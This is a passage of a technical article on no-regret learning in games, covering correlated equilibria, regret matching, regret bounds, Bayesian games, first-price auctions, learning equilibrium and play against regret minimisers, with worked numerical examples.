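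Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, because each player uses only best responses to what the others do. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by deviating from any single instruction cannot gain by ignoring all of them. A coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium.

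Hartline separates the three concepts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and each player gets −6 in a tie.

| Distribution of play | Average payoff | Nash | Correlated | Coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players choose independently, each action with probability 1/3 | −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The six combinations without a tie, equally likely | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
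| (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), equally likely | 0 | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, committing to Rock would earn 0, Paper −3.5 and Scissors −2.5, so no fixed action does better than following the recommendations. But a player told to use Paper knows that the opponent has been told to use Scissors, and would rather use Rock.

### Why small regret leads to equilibrium

The link between regret and these equilibria takes only a few lines to prove. Let z(s) be the fraction of the T rounds in which the players used profile s, so that z is the empirical distribution of play. Grouping together the rounds with the same profile gives

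(1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(k, bₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, bₜ)] = Σₛ z(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)].

The left side is player i's average regret for not always using k. The right side is the sum from the definition of coarse correlated equilibrium, with z in place of ψ. If every player's external regret is at most εT, no player could gain more than ε on average by committing to a fixed action, so z is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε. If all the average regrets go to zero, every limit point of z satisfies the inequalities exactly, so z approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

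Restricting both sums to the rounds in which player i used j gives the condition for correlated equilibrium. Swap regret adds up, over all actions j, the most that the player could have gained by replacing j with another action. Every player's swap regret therefore vanishes relative to T exactly when the empirical distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found the first learning procedure that achieves this in 1997. The players don't need a traffic light or any other mediator, because their shared history can correlate their actions.

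Points in both sets are also easy to compute, because the conditions that define the sets are linear in the probabilities. With two players and ten actions each, a correlated equilibrium is any solution of 180 linear inequalities in 100 probabilities that are nonnegative and sum to one. A coarse correlated equilibrium has to satisfy only 20 such inequalities. A linear program can also find a particular solution, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that the joint probabilities be products of the players' separate probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to compute correlated equilibria in polynomial time even in many large games with a compact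 description (cited in Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*).

### Regret matching

In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) propose a rule simple enough for a player to run by hand after each round.

1. Take the action j from the last round. For each other action k, add up how much more the player would have earned by using k in every past round in which the player used j.
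2. Divide by the number of rounds so far, and replace negative results with zero. This is the average regret for j against k.
3. Switch to k with probability equal to this regret divided by a constant μ, and otherwise repeat j. The constant must be large enough that repeating j always has positive probability.

Here is one possible run for the two drivers, with μ = 4. The last two columns give the row driver's figure first.

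| Round | Row driver | Column driver | Payoffs | Average regret for the latest action | Chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go | Go | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | Wait | Wait | 6, 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| 3 | Wait | Wait | 6, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17 |
| 4 | Go | Wait | 7, 2 | 0.25, 0 | 0.06, 0 |
| 5 | Go | Wait | 7, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the collision in round 1, each driver would have got 2 by waiting, so each switches with probability 2/4, and here both do. In rounds 2 and 3, each would have got 7 instead of 6 by going, and after round 3 the row driver switches. By the end of round 4, the row driver has used Go in rounds 1 and 4. Waiting instead would have gained 2 in round 1 and lost 1 in round 4, a total gain of 1, or an average of 0.25 per round. After round 5 the total is zero. The column driver has no regret either, since going would have gained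 1 in each of rounds 2 and 3 and lost 2 in each of rounds 4 and 5, so neither driver ever switches again.

In matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in definite actions, play can never settle on one pair of actions. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses the rule, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, in every finite game. The distribution need not converge to a single point in that set. Unless it converges to a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, it keeps leaving the set, because if it stayed inside, players would have no regret and would stop switching actions.

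A variant of the rule works for a single player against any opponents. Suppose a player has two actions, with a regret of 3 for having played action 1 instead of action 2 and a regret of 1 for the reverse. The player then uses action 1 with probability 1/4 and action 2 with probability 3/4. Let d be the amount by which action 2 beats action 1 in the next round. On average, the first regret changes by d/4 and the second by −3d/4. Weighted by the current regrets, these changes cancel, since 3 × d/4 = 1 × 3d/4. This holds for every d, so the opponents cannot, on average, push the regrets further in their current direction.

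With more actions, the player chooses probabilities that balance the regret flowing into and out of each action. The squared length of the vector of positive total regrets then grows by at most a constant per round on average, so regret grows no faster than √T.

The original rule requires players to know their own payoffs and to see what the others did. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell adapt it to players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, and may not even know how many opponents they have.

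### How fast regret can fall

Regret of order √(T log d), where d is the number of actions, is the best that any rule can guarantee against opponents who may do anything. A player can achieve lower regret against other learners if they change their strategies gradually, because each round's payoffs then resemble the previous round's. The Optimistic Hedge rule uses this by counting the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round's. Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015 that regret grows only like T^(1/4) when all players use such rules. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, reduced the bound for n players to order n · log d · (log T)⁴.

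*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and, independently, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) removed the dependence on T by giving rules under which no player's regret ever exceeds a fixed bound, in any finite game. One obstacle had been that the older proofs controlled only the players' total regret. A player who does better than every fixed action has negative regret, which can offset another player's large positive regret in that total. Several newer rules therefore slow down a player who is far ahead.

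The first bounds grew like n²¹ and n³ in the number of players n. In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) prove that a variant of regret matching keeps regret below 96√n(2 + log d) when each player has d actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With two players and ten actions, this is about 584. Ordinary Hedge guarantees regret of at most about 3√T after T rounds, which is smaller for the first 37,000 rounds. To reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of 0.001, the new rule needs at most 584,000 rounds and Hedge at most 9.2 million.

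The regret of Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate depends on the number of players. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in two-player games, a suitable rate keeps regret below order d log d however long play continues. Some three-player games force regret exponential in d, and regret can grow in proportion to T unless the rate is exponentially small.

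This happens because of the forecast. When payoffs oscillate with frequency ω, the regret per round changes in proportion to ½ − cos ω. Optimism therefore lowers regret if a cycle takes more than six rounds and raises it if a cycle takes fewer. Small learning rates produce only slow cycles at first. But in the game that Dagan and colleagues construct, two players' actions form a chain of blocks, each oscillating twice as fast as the one before, so the third player eventually faces a cycle of four rounds.

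Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid this by lowering each player's learning rate when that player is far ahead. Regret then stays below 5120√n log d, and a player whose opponents do not cooperate still has regret of order √(T log d).

Swap regret is harder to reduce than external regret. One general method, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, runs a separate external-regret algorithm for each action and mixes their recommendations. The table leaves out constant factors.

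| | Against any opponents | All players use a suitable rule, 2021–22 | All players use a suitable rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | √(T log d) | n · log d · (log T)⁴ | √n · log d |
| Swap regret | √(T d log d) | n · d^(5/2) · log T | A polynomial in n and d |

Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved the logarithmic bound on swap regret in 2022. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a bound within a factor of √n of theirs for players who do not know the scale of their payoffs in advance. In *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026), Pollatos and Marchesi attribute the constant bound to Mai.

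The dependence on d matters in games with an order of moves, where every complete plan counts as an action. The three-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player about two million plans. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the standard bounds guarantee external regret of at most 0.1 per play against any opponents after about 5,800 plays of the whole game. They guarantee the same level of swap regret only after about 12 billion plays.

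In 2023, Yuval Dagan and others, and independently Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, found a way to minimise swap regret wherever a player can minimise external regret. With this method, the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε grows like a power of log d instead of d. But the power is of order 1/ε, so the method helps only when d is enormous and the player tolerates a fairly large error. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2024 that the large number of rounds is partly unavoidable, because in some games with an order of moves, making the average swap regret small can take more rounds than any polynomial in the size of the game.

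All the fast rates assume that players see what each of their actions would have earned on average against the opponents' mixed strategies. Abbadi and colleagues point out that players who see only their own realised payoffs cannot, in general, keep regret constant.

### Strictly dominated actions

A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Suppose that two friends try to meet at one of two cafés, east or west, and each can walk or take a taxi. Meeting is worth 1 to each of them, and the taxi costs 0.1 and saves no time. Walking to a café is better than taking a taxi to it whatever the other friend does, so both taxi actions are strictly dominated.

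Now suppose that both friends take a taxi east in half the rounds and both take a taxi west in the other half. Each gets 0.9 per round. A friend who commits in advance to a single action meets the other only half the time and gets at most 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with external regret of −0.4 per round. Their swap regret is 0.1 per round, because each could have walked to whichever café they took a taxi to.

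Players never use strictly dominated actions in a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use one would always gain by using another action. Players who want to avoid dominated actions can therefore minimise swap regret, though this takes more rounds, as described above.

Common external-regret rules also avoid it in practice. Under Hedge, a taxi east falls another 0.1 behind a walk east in total payoff each round. With a learning rate of 0.1, the taxi is about 22,000 times less likely than the walk after 1,000 rounds. Any rule that rarely uses actions with a clearly lower average payoff in hindsight also avoids it. Hartline calls such rules mean-based. The objection is a good reason not to use coarse correlated equilibrium by itself as a prediction, but a weaker reason to reject the rules that lead to it.

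### Averages instead of single rounds

The guarantee covers the whole record of play, and the strategies in any one round may be far from equilibrium. If the players in Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game take turns best responding, starting from (Rock, Scissors), they cycle repeatedly through the six combinations that aren't ties. Over complete cycles they have no swap regret, and the empirical distribution is exactly the correlated equilibrium in the second row of the table, but their actions never settle. Whether any rule can make play itself settle is a question about convergence to Nash equilibrium.

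Players usually care about their average payoff, which in this example is 0 per round instead of the −2 of the Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium when both have vanishing regret. Poker programs that beat the best human players rely on this fact. In other games the average strategies need not be close to any equilibrium, and the theorem is little help in predicting tomorrow's play.

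### Opponents who react

Regret compares a player's payoff with what other actions would have earned against the same moves by the opponents. In a repeated game, the opponents might have responded to those other actions by moving differently. Suppose a player cooperates for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with an opponent who cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The player gets 300. Always defecting would have earned 500 against the opponent's actual moves, so external regret is 200. But if the player had defected from the start, the opponent would have defected from the second round on, and the player's total would have been 5 + 99 = 104.

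A regret minimiser cannot sustain cooperation, because every round in which it cooperates adds at least 1 to its regret for not always defecting. Under Soleymani and Piliouras's bound, adjusted for payoffs between 0 and 5, two players would each cooperate in at most about 1,800 rounds on average, however long they played. Kalai and Lehrer's players, who consider how the others will react, can cooperate forever.

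Treating whole strategies for the repeated game as actions does not help, because the player would need to know how the opponent would have responded to each strategy the player never tried, and the record of play does not contain that. An opponent who plans ahead can also exploit some learning rules with vanishing external regret, but cannot exploit those with vanishing swap regret when the players repeat an ordinary one-shot game.

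Regret is a sensible measure when a player's choice has little effect on what others do later, as with a driver among thousands of strangers or a small bidder in a large auction. Nash's mass-action interpretation describes the same kind of setting. When two firms watch each other's prices for years, low regret may mean only that both have failed to notice a more profitable way to play.

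## Regret learning when players have private information

The regret rules described so far assume that a player's payoffs stay the same from round to round, but in many repeated games they change. An advertiser may bid thousands of times a day for space on the same web page, and each visitor is worth a different amount to it. In such games, each player's type is drawn at random in every round, and a strategy assigns an action to each type. With k actions and m types, there are k^m strategies. A bidder with ten possible values and eleven possible bids has about 26 billion strategies.

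External regret remains easy to handle because the best rule in hindsight is the best single action for each type, so a player can run a separate copy of Hedge for each type. Swap regret is more complicated because a player might regret individual actions, regret whole rules, or wish they had behaved as if they were another type. Each possibility leads to a different equilibrium concept.

### Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium

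*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) treats each type as a separate player, as Selten had suggested to Harsanyi. In every round each type of each player picks an action, chance selects one type per player, and only the selected types play and receive payoffs. Each type follows a rule with vanishing external regret. It needs to observe only its own payoffs and need not know how common the other players' types are.

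Suppose there are two players with rules r₁ and r₂, and let ψ be a joint distribution over pairs of rules. It is a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every type t of player 1 and every action a,

Σ ψ(r₁, r₂) Σₛ p(s | t) [u(a, r₂(s), t) − u(r₁(t), r₂(s), t)] ≤ 0,

and the same holds for player 2. The outer sum runs over pairs of rules, and p(s | t) is the probability that the opponent's type is s. The condition means that no type can gain on average by committing to one action in advance.

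Hartline and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the record of play approaches the set of these equilibria. They group the rounds by the pair of rules the players used. The players choose their rules before chance draws the types, so in any group that keeps growing, the frequencies of the types approach their true probabilities. Groups that stop growing make up a vanishing share of the record. Each type's average regret therefore approaches the left side of the inequality, and because regret vanishes, the limit is at most zero.

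The result need not be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, let the incumbent be tough with probability 0.3. Suppose the newcomer enters in half the rounds, when tough incumbents fight and soft ones accommodate, and stays out in the other half, when both types plan to fight. The newcomer gets 0.2 on average, more than the ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 1 = −0.3 from always entering or the 0 from always staying out. Neither type of incumbent can gain by always choosing the same action, so this is a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the newcomer's decision could not vary with the incumbent's plans in this way.

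### What a mediator knows

When players have private information, a definition of correlated equilibrium must specify whether the mediator who advises them knows their types and what a disobedient player can do. Fujii (2023) compares four definitions in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*.

The entry game illustrates the differences. Suppose the incumbent gets 2 if the newcomer stays out. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent gets 1 from the response its type prefers and 0 from the other. The newcomer would like to be told to enter only when the incumbent is soft, which would earn it 0.7 on average instead of 0.4.

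| Definition | What the mediator does | What a player can do instead of obeying | Can the newcomer get this advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian solution | Learns every type, then recommends actions | Change the action | Yes |
| Communication equilibrium | Asks the players for their types, then recommends actions | Lie about the type and change the action | No, because soft incumbents would claim to be tough |
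| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | Picks rules without regard to types, then tells each player only the action for their actual type | Change the action | No, because the advice cannot depend on the incumbent's type |
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Picks rules without knowing the types and tells each player their whole rule | Change the whole rule | No, for the same reason |

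Fujii uses "Bayes correlated equilibrium" for the whole family, but many economists use the term for something close to the Bayesian solution, in which the mediator may know even more than the players do.

If a soft incumbent instead got 3 when the newcomer entered, perhaps because a second shop attracts customers to the street, it would report its type honestly. The newcomer's preferred advice would then be part of a communication equilibrium. Regret learners still could not reproduce it, because the newcomer never sees the incumbent's type before choosing. When players choose their rules independently in each round, the record they produce is always a mixture of rules picked without regard to types.

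The difference between the last two definitions is that a whole rule can reveal more than one action does. In one of Fujii's examples, translated into coins, the Matcher has two equally likely types that do not affect payoffs, and the other player gets nothing either way. The mediator picks one of four plans with equal probability:

| Matcher's coin as type 1 | Matcher's coin as type 2 | Other player's coin |
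|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Tails | Tails | Heads |
| Heads | Tails | Tails |
| Tails | Heads | Tails |

A Matcher who hears only "Heads" learns nothing about the other coin and wins half the time whatever they do. If the Matcher hears the whole rule instead, they know that the other coin shows Heads exactly when its two instructions agree, and they can win every round. The plan is therefore an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium but not a strategic-form one.

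Each of the last three definitions has a matching kind of regret. If players' average regret over individual actions, computed separately for each type, goes to zero, the record of play approaches the agent-normal-form equilibria, and the standard swap-regret bound of order √(T k log k) still applies. If their average regret over whole rules goes to zero, the record approaches the strategic-form equilibria, but Fujii's bound on this regret is of order √(T k^m log k). The bidder with 26 billion rules could still have large average regret after tens of billions of rounds.

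Fujii's main proposal lies between the two. A player's untruthful swap regret is the most they could have gained by having each of their types imitate some other type and then replace the resulting actions. When every player keeps this regret small, the record of play approaches a communication equilibrium that is also an agent-normal-form equilibrium. An efficient algorithm keeps the regret below order √(T · max(log m, k log k)), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of types, m, therefore affects the leading term only when it is larger than about k^k.

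### Profile swap regret

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues look for a form of regret that learners can keep low to protect themselves from opponents who plan ahead in two-player games with private types. Keeping swap regret low gives this protection in ordinary one-shot games.

Different mixtures of rules can produce the same behaviour. A Matcher who shows Heads half the time, whichever type they are, might be mixing "always Heads" with "always Tails", or mixing the two rules that show a different face for each type. Replacing one rule with another would affect these mixtures differently, so the learner's swap regret depends on which mixture we use to describe their behaviour.

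Profile swap regret is defined from the average record instead. Let xₜ list the learner's probability of each action for each type in round t, and let yₜ do the same for the opponent. The record φ is the average over all rounds of xₜ ⊗ yₜ, which contains the product of every entry of xₜ with every entry of yₜ. It can usually be split in many ways into weighted parts,

φ = Σ_j λ_j (x_j ⊗ y_j),

in each of which the two players act independently. The profile swap regret is

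T · min Σ_j λ_j [max_x u(x, y_j) − u(x_j, y_j)],

where the minimum is over all such splits and u is the learner's payoff. If it is zero, the record could have come from a learner who best responded to a series of fixed strategies.

Vanishing profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient to prevent an opponent from exploiting the learner. If the regret vanishes, the opponent's average payoff is an average of what they would get from several fixed strategies, each met by a best response, so it cannot exceed what the best fixed strategy would earn against a best response. Conversely, if an opponent can make the learner's profile swap regret grow in proportion to T, then for some payoffs the opponent would profit from doing so.

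Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps profile swap regret at order √T over T rounds. It runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the game, even though computing a learner's profile swap regret from the record of play is NP-hard. The algorithm avoids that computation by starting with too many constraints on the record, some of them false. When it reaches a constraint that the learner could not satisfy, that constraint must be false, so the algorithm discards it along with others like it.

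This algorithm requires the learner to know the game and see the opponent's mixed rule after each round. If learners see only what each of their own actions would have earned, they need to minimise a larger quantity, polytope swap regret, to be protected in every game, and this algorithm does not minimise it.

When both players keep profile swap regret small, the record of play approaches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call a profile correlated equilibrium. In a game without private information, a mediator could produce the same outcomes. With private types, a mediator who recommends whole rules cannot achieve the payoffs of some profile correlated equilibria in some games. This is because each player's lack of regret may depend on a different way of splitting the record, whereas a mediator's advice has to satisfy both players at once. If only one player has private information, as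 when a seller sets a price for a buyer whose value is unknown, a mediator can achieve all of these payoffs.

### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the rival follows an increasing rule β. A bidder with value v who bids β(w) wins whenever the rival's value is below w, and so expects

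w · (v − β(w)).

In a symmetric equilibrium, the best choice of w must be v. Setting the derivative to zero at w = v gives v = β(v) + vβ′(v), and the right side is the derivative of vβ(v). Integrating gives vβ(v) = v²/2, so each bidder bids half their value, β(v) = v/2. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 0.32. The seller receives half the higher value, which is 1/3 on average.

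Whether regret learners must reach the Bayesian Nash equilibrium depends on whether other Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria exist. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) proves that none do if lower values are strictly more likely than higher ones and, in each round, all bidders use the same smooth rule, with bids that never fall as values rise. For other distributions, the proof requires bids that strictly increase with value, and Ahunbay and Bichler know of no learning algorithm that guarantees this.

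Uniform values are on the boundary. If both bidders bid 0 and a coin toss decides the winner, a bidder with value v expects v/2. Winning for certain at the equilibrium bid would be worth the same, v − v/2 = v/2. If high values are more common, so that a value is below v with probability v², the equilibrium bid is 2v/3. A certain win at that price is worth only v/3, so bidding low together is more attractive. For uniform values, Ahunbay and Bichler's calculations with two bidders and up to 21 possible values and bids suggest that learners approach the equilibrium as the grid gets finer, but the researchers have not proved it.

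When the condition fails, bidders can have no external regret and still pay very little. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a bidder with value 0 stays out. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 expects 0.5 and the seller receives 0.25 on average. Now suppose that whenever both bidders value the item, they submit the same bid, which varies from round to round. This bid is at most x with probability 1.27/(1 − x) − 1, for x between 0 and 0.365, so it is 0 in about 27% of these rounds. A bidder with value 1 then expects 0.635. Always bidding b, or just above it, for any b in this range would win with probability ½ + ½ × [1.27/(1 − b) − 1] = 0.635/(1 − b) and so also earn 0.635. Neither bidder has external regret, yet the seller receives only 0.115 on average, less than half the equilibrium revenue.

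Ahunbay and Bichler find similar pooling among high-value bidders in auctions with continuous values. They conclude that vanishing regret alone cannot rule out collusion in markets such as online advertising, even when no bidder intends to collude. Particular algorithms may do better than the regret condition guarantees. Ahunbay and Bichler point to many experiments in which learning algorithms reached equilibrium, and they cite a proof by Feng and colleagues that, with uniform values and a long initial period of random bidding, mean-based learners very probably bid within one grid step of the equilibrium. In all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, the equilibrium is unique under much weaker conditions.

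The item can go to the right bidder even when revenue is low. In the example above, it always goes to someone who values it, if anyone does. Hartline and colleagues show that when values are independent, regret learners in a first-price auction achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest possible total value on average. When values are fixed, a simple argument gives a weaker bound of one half. The bidder with the highest value v could always bid v/2, and would then either win and gain v/2 or lose because the price was at least v/2. A bidder without regret does at least as well on average, so the payoff plus the price averages at least v/2. With private values, bidders do not know who has the highest value, but each can draw random values for their rivals and bid half their own value only if it is higher. The argument then still works on average. The guarantee may take very many rounds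 to apply, because Hartline and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of combinations of rules, which is about 7 × 10²⁰ for two bidders with ten possible values and eleven possible bids each.

Bidders with vanishing swap regret cannot keep prices low in this way. A bidder who knows that the rival is making the same bid would gain by raising it slightly. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, measure how quickly this drives up revenue when each bidder's value is fixed and bids are multiples of 1/k. In a correlated equilibrium with an error of ε, revenue is at least

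v₂ − 3/k − (a constant) · εk²,

where v₂ is the second-highest value. For two bidders who both value the item at 1, this is nearly 1 when k is large and ε is small enough. By contrast, a coarse correlated equilibrium of the kind described above can bring revenue down to 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26.

With the best swap-regret rules for arbitrary opponents, revenue comes within 3/k plus order ε of v₂ after about k⁵/ε² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier bounds grew faster than any power of k. For k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the new bound is still 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take about 3,000 years at one auction per millisecond. If all bidders use the faster rules designed for play among learners, the bound grows only as 1/ε. Ipsen and Skoulakis's simulations converge faster than their bound guarantees, both with fixed values and with values redrawn in every round, though their theorem does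 not cover redrawn values.

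## Learning rules as the strategies: equilibrium between learners

The theorems above describe where play goes when bidders use a given learning rule. They do not show whether a player should pick that rule, given the rules the others use. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argue that the designer of an artificial agent picks a learning rule much as a player picks a move, in a game against other designers. On this view, the learning rules themselves should be in equilibrium.

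Low regret does not ensure this, because regret does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to other choices. Suppose one opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates forever if you cooperate in the first round and defects forever otherwise, while another opponent does the reverse. You cannot try both openings, so no rule is best against every opponent, and a rule can only be a best response to particular other rules.

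### Efficient learning equilibrium

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, two players with k actions each repeat a game whose payoffs they do not know. They have no prior over possible games either, unlike Harsanyi's players. After each round they see both actions and both payoffs, which is called perfect monitoring. Let Uᵢ(M, π, ρ) be player i's long-run average payoff when the game is M and the players use the rules π and ρ. The two rules are a learning equilibrium if, for every game M and all other rules π′ and ρ′,

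U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(M, π, ρ).

Because this holds for every M, neither player would want to switch rules even after learning the payoffs.

An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. For any small ε and δ, there must be a number of rounds T, polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/δ, such that

(a) after T or more rounds, each player's average payoff is at most ε below what they would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and

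(b) a player who abandons the rule gains at most ε on average once T more rounds have passed, except with probability δ.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium always exists under perfect monitoring. Their rule has three parts.

1. Explore: player 1 uses each action k times in a row while player 2 runs through all k actions in order, k times over. After k² rounds both know every payoff.
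2. Settle: both compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, with a shared procedure for choosing if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. Punish: if one player departs from this plan, the other ignores their own payoff and tries to make the deviator's as low as possible.

A player may have to start punishing before knowing the payoffs. The punisher therefore assumes that every combination of actions not yet seen gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and plays the mixture that would punish the deviator most if this were true. Either the deviator does as badly as the punisher expects, or the punisher discovers a new entry in the payoff matrix, which can happen at most k² times.

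Suppose the two drivers at the one-lane bridge use this rule, but the column driver goes in the first round instead of waiting. The row driver waits, so the row driver gets 2 and the column driver gets 7. It now seems to the row driver that going would leave the column driver with 0 whatever the column driver does, so the row driver goes. If the column driver responds by waiting, the row driver sees that the column driver gets 2. Waiting with probability 2/9 then seems better, since it appears to limit the column driver to 1.56. Once both happen to wait in the same round, the row driver sees that the column driver gets 6, and from then on always goes, which gives the column driver at most 2.

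A player's security level is the highest average payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It is 2 for either driver. Every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, and punishment pushes a deviator down to that level, so deviating cannot benefit them for long.

The construction requires both players to agree in advance to explore in the same order and choose among equilibria in the same way. The definition does not require punishment to be in the punisher's interest, so an equilibrium can again depend on an empty threat. If side payments are allowed, a similar rule reaches the highest total payoff in any game.

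### What the players must see

An equilibrium between learners may not exist if players see each other's actions but only their own payoffs. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's counterexample, the row player cannot tell two games apart.

| Actions (row, column) | Row player's payoff in both games | Column player's payoff in game A | Column player's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 6 | 0 | 9 |
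| Top, Right | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 500 | 10 |

In game A, Right is always better for the column player, and the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right). In game B, Left is always better for the column player, and the only equilibrium is (Top, Left). An efficient learning equilibrium must therefore lead to the equilibrium of whichever game is being played. But in game B the column player can behave exactly as in game A. The row player then ends up choosing Bottom, so the column player gets 10 instead of 9 and the row player gets 1 instead of 6.

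When both players always receive the same payoff, neither gains by pretending, and even less information is enough. Each player needs to see only their own action and payoff. They choose at random for long enough to try every combination of actions, and then each repeats the action they were using when the best payoff first occurred. For example, two friends who are equally happy to meet at either of two cafés might go to different ones if each returned to the site of just any past meeting, so both return to the café where they first met.

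### Playing against a regret minimiser

An opponent who knows that a player minimises regret can take this into account when planning. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call this opponent the optimizer. They compare the optimizer's average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing publicly to a mixed strategy and letting the other player best respond, with ties broken in the committing player's favour.

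In the Nash equilibrium of the parking game, the motorist and the warden both get 0 on average. If the warden instead commits to patrolling 49% of the time, illegal parking is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average, so the motorist always parks illegally. The warden loses 1 for each patrol and gains 2 for each offender caught, for an average of 0.49 × (2 − 1) = 0.49. The warden's Stackelberg value is 0.5.

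Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value by repeating a suitable mixture, without announcing it, provided that the learner has vanishing external regret and no weakly dominated actions. A learner who kept using anything but the best response to that mixture would build up regret.

If the learner has vanishing swap regret, the optimizer cannot get more than this. The argument is the same as for profile swap regret, except that the rounds are grouped by the learner's action. In any sizeable group, the learner's action is almost a best response to the optimizer's average play, so the optimizer gets about what they would get by committing to that average.

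A bound on ordinary external regret does not protect the learner in this way when it has three or more actions. In Deng and colleagues' example, with one payoff changed to a round number, the optimizer chooses the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants (Bottom, Right). But a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle, and if Bottom comes up at most half the time, Right gives the optimizer at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. Suppose instead that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, as Hedge and other mean-based rules almost do over a long game. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

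| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Middle would have lost the learner 500 points in the first half. It would earn 1 in every round of the second half, but recovering the loss would take all of those rounds, so the learner never plays it. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round. The learner has no external regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 in total, but playing Middle whenever it played Right would have gained it 450 points.

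With only two actions, a learner who has low external regret also has low swap regret. External regret covers every swap except exchanging the two actions, and the gain from that exchange is the sum of the gains from always using one and always using the other. This kind of exploitation is therefore possible only against a learner with at least three actions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mark Braverman and others that a seller in an auction can take the entire surplus from a bidder who uses a standard learning rule.

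*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that if a rule does not keep swap regret low, an opponent can get substantially more than the Stackelberg value against it in some game. In ordinary one-shot games played repeatedly, low swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to guarantee a learner protection from this. The protection may take a long time to become effective, as in an example from Hartline where the opponent's payoff falls to the Stackelberg value very slowly.

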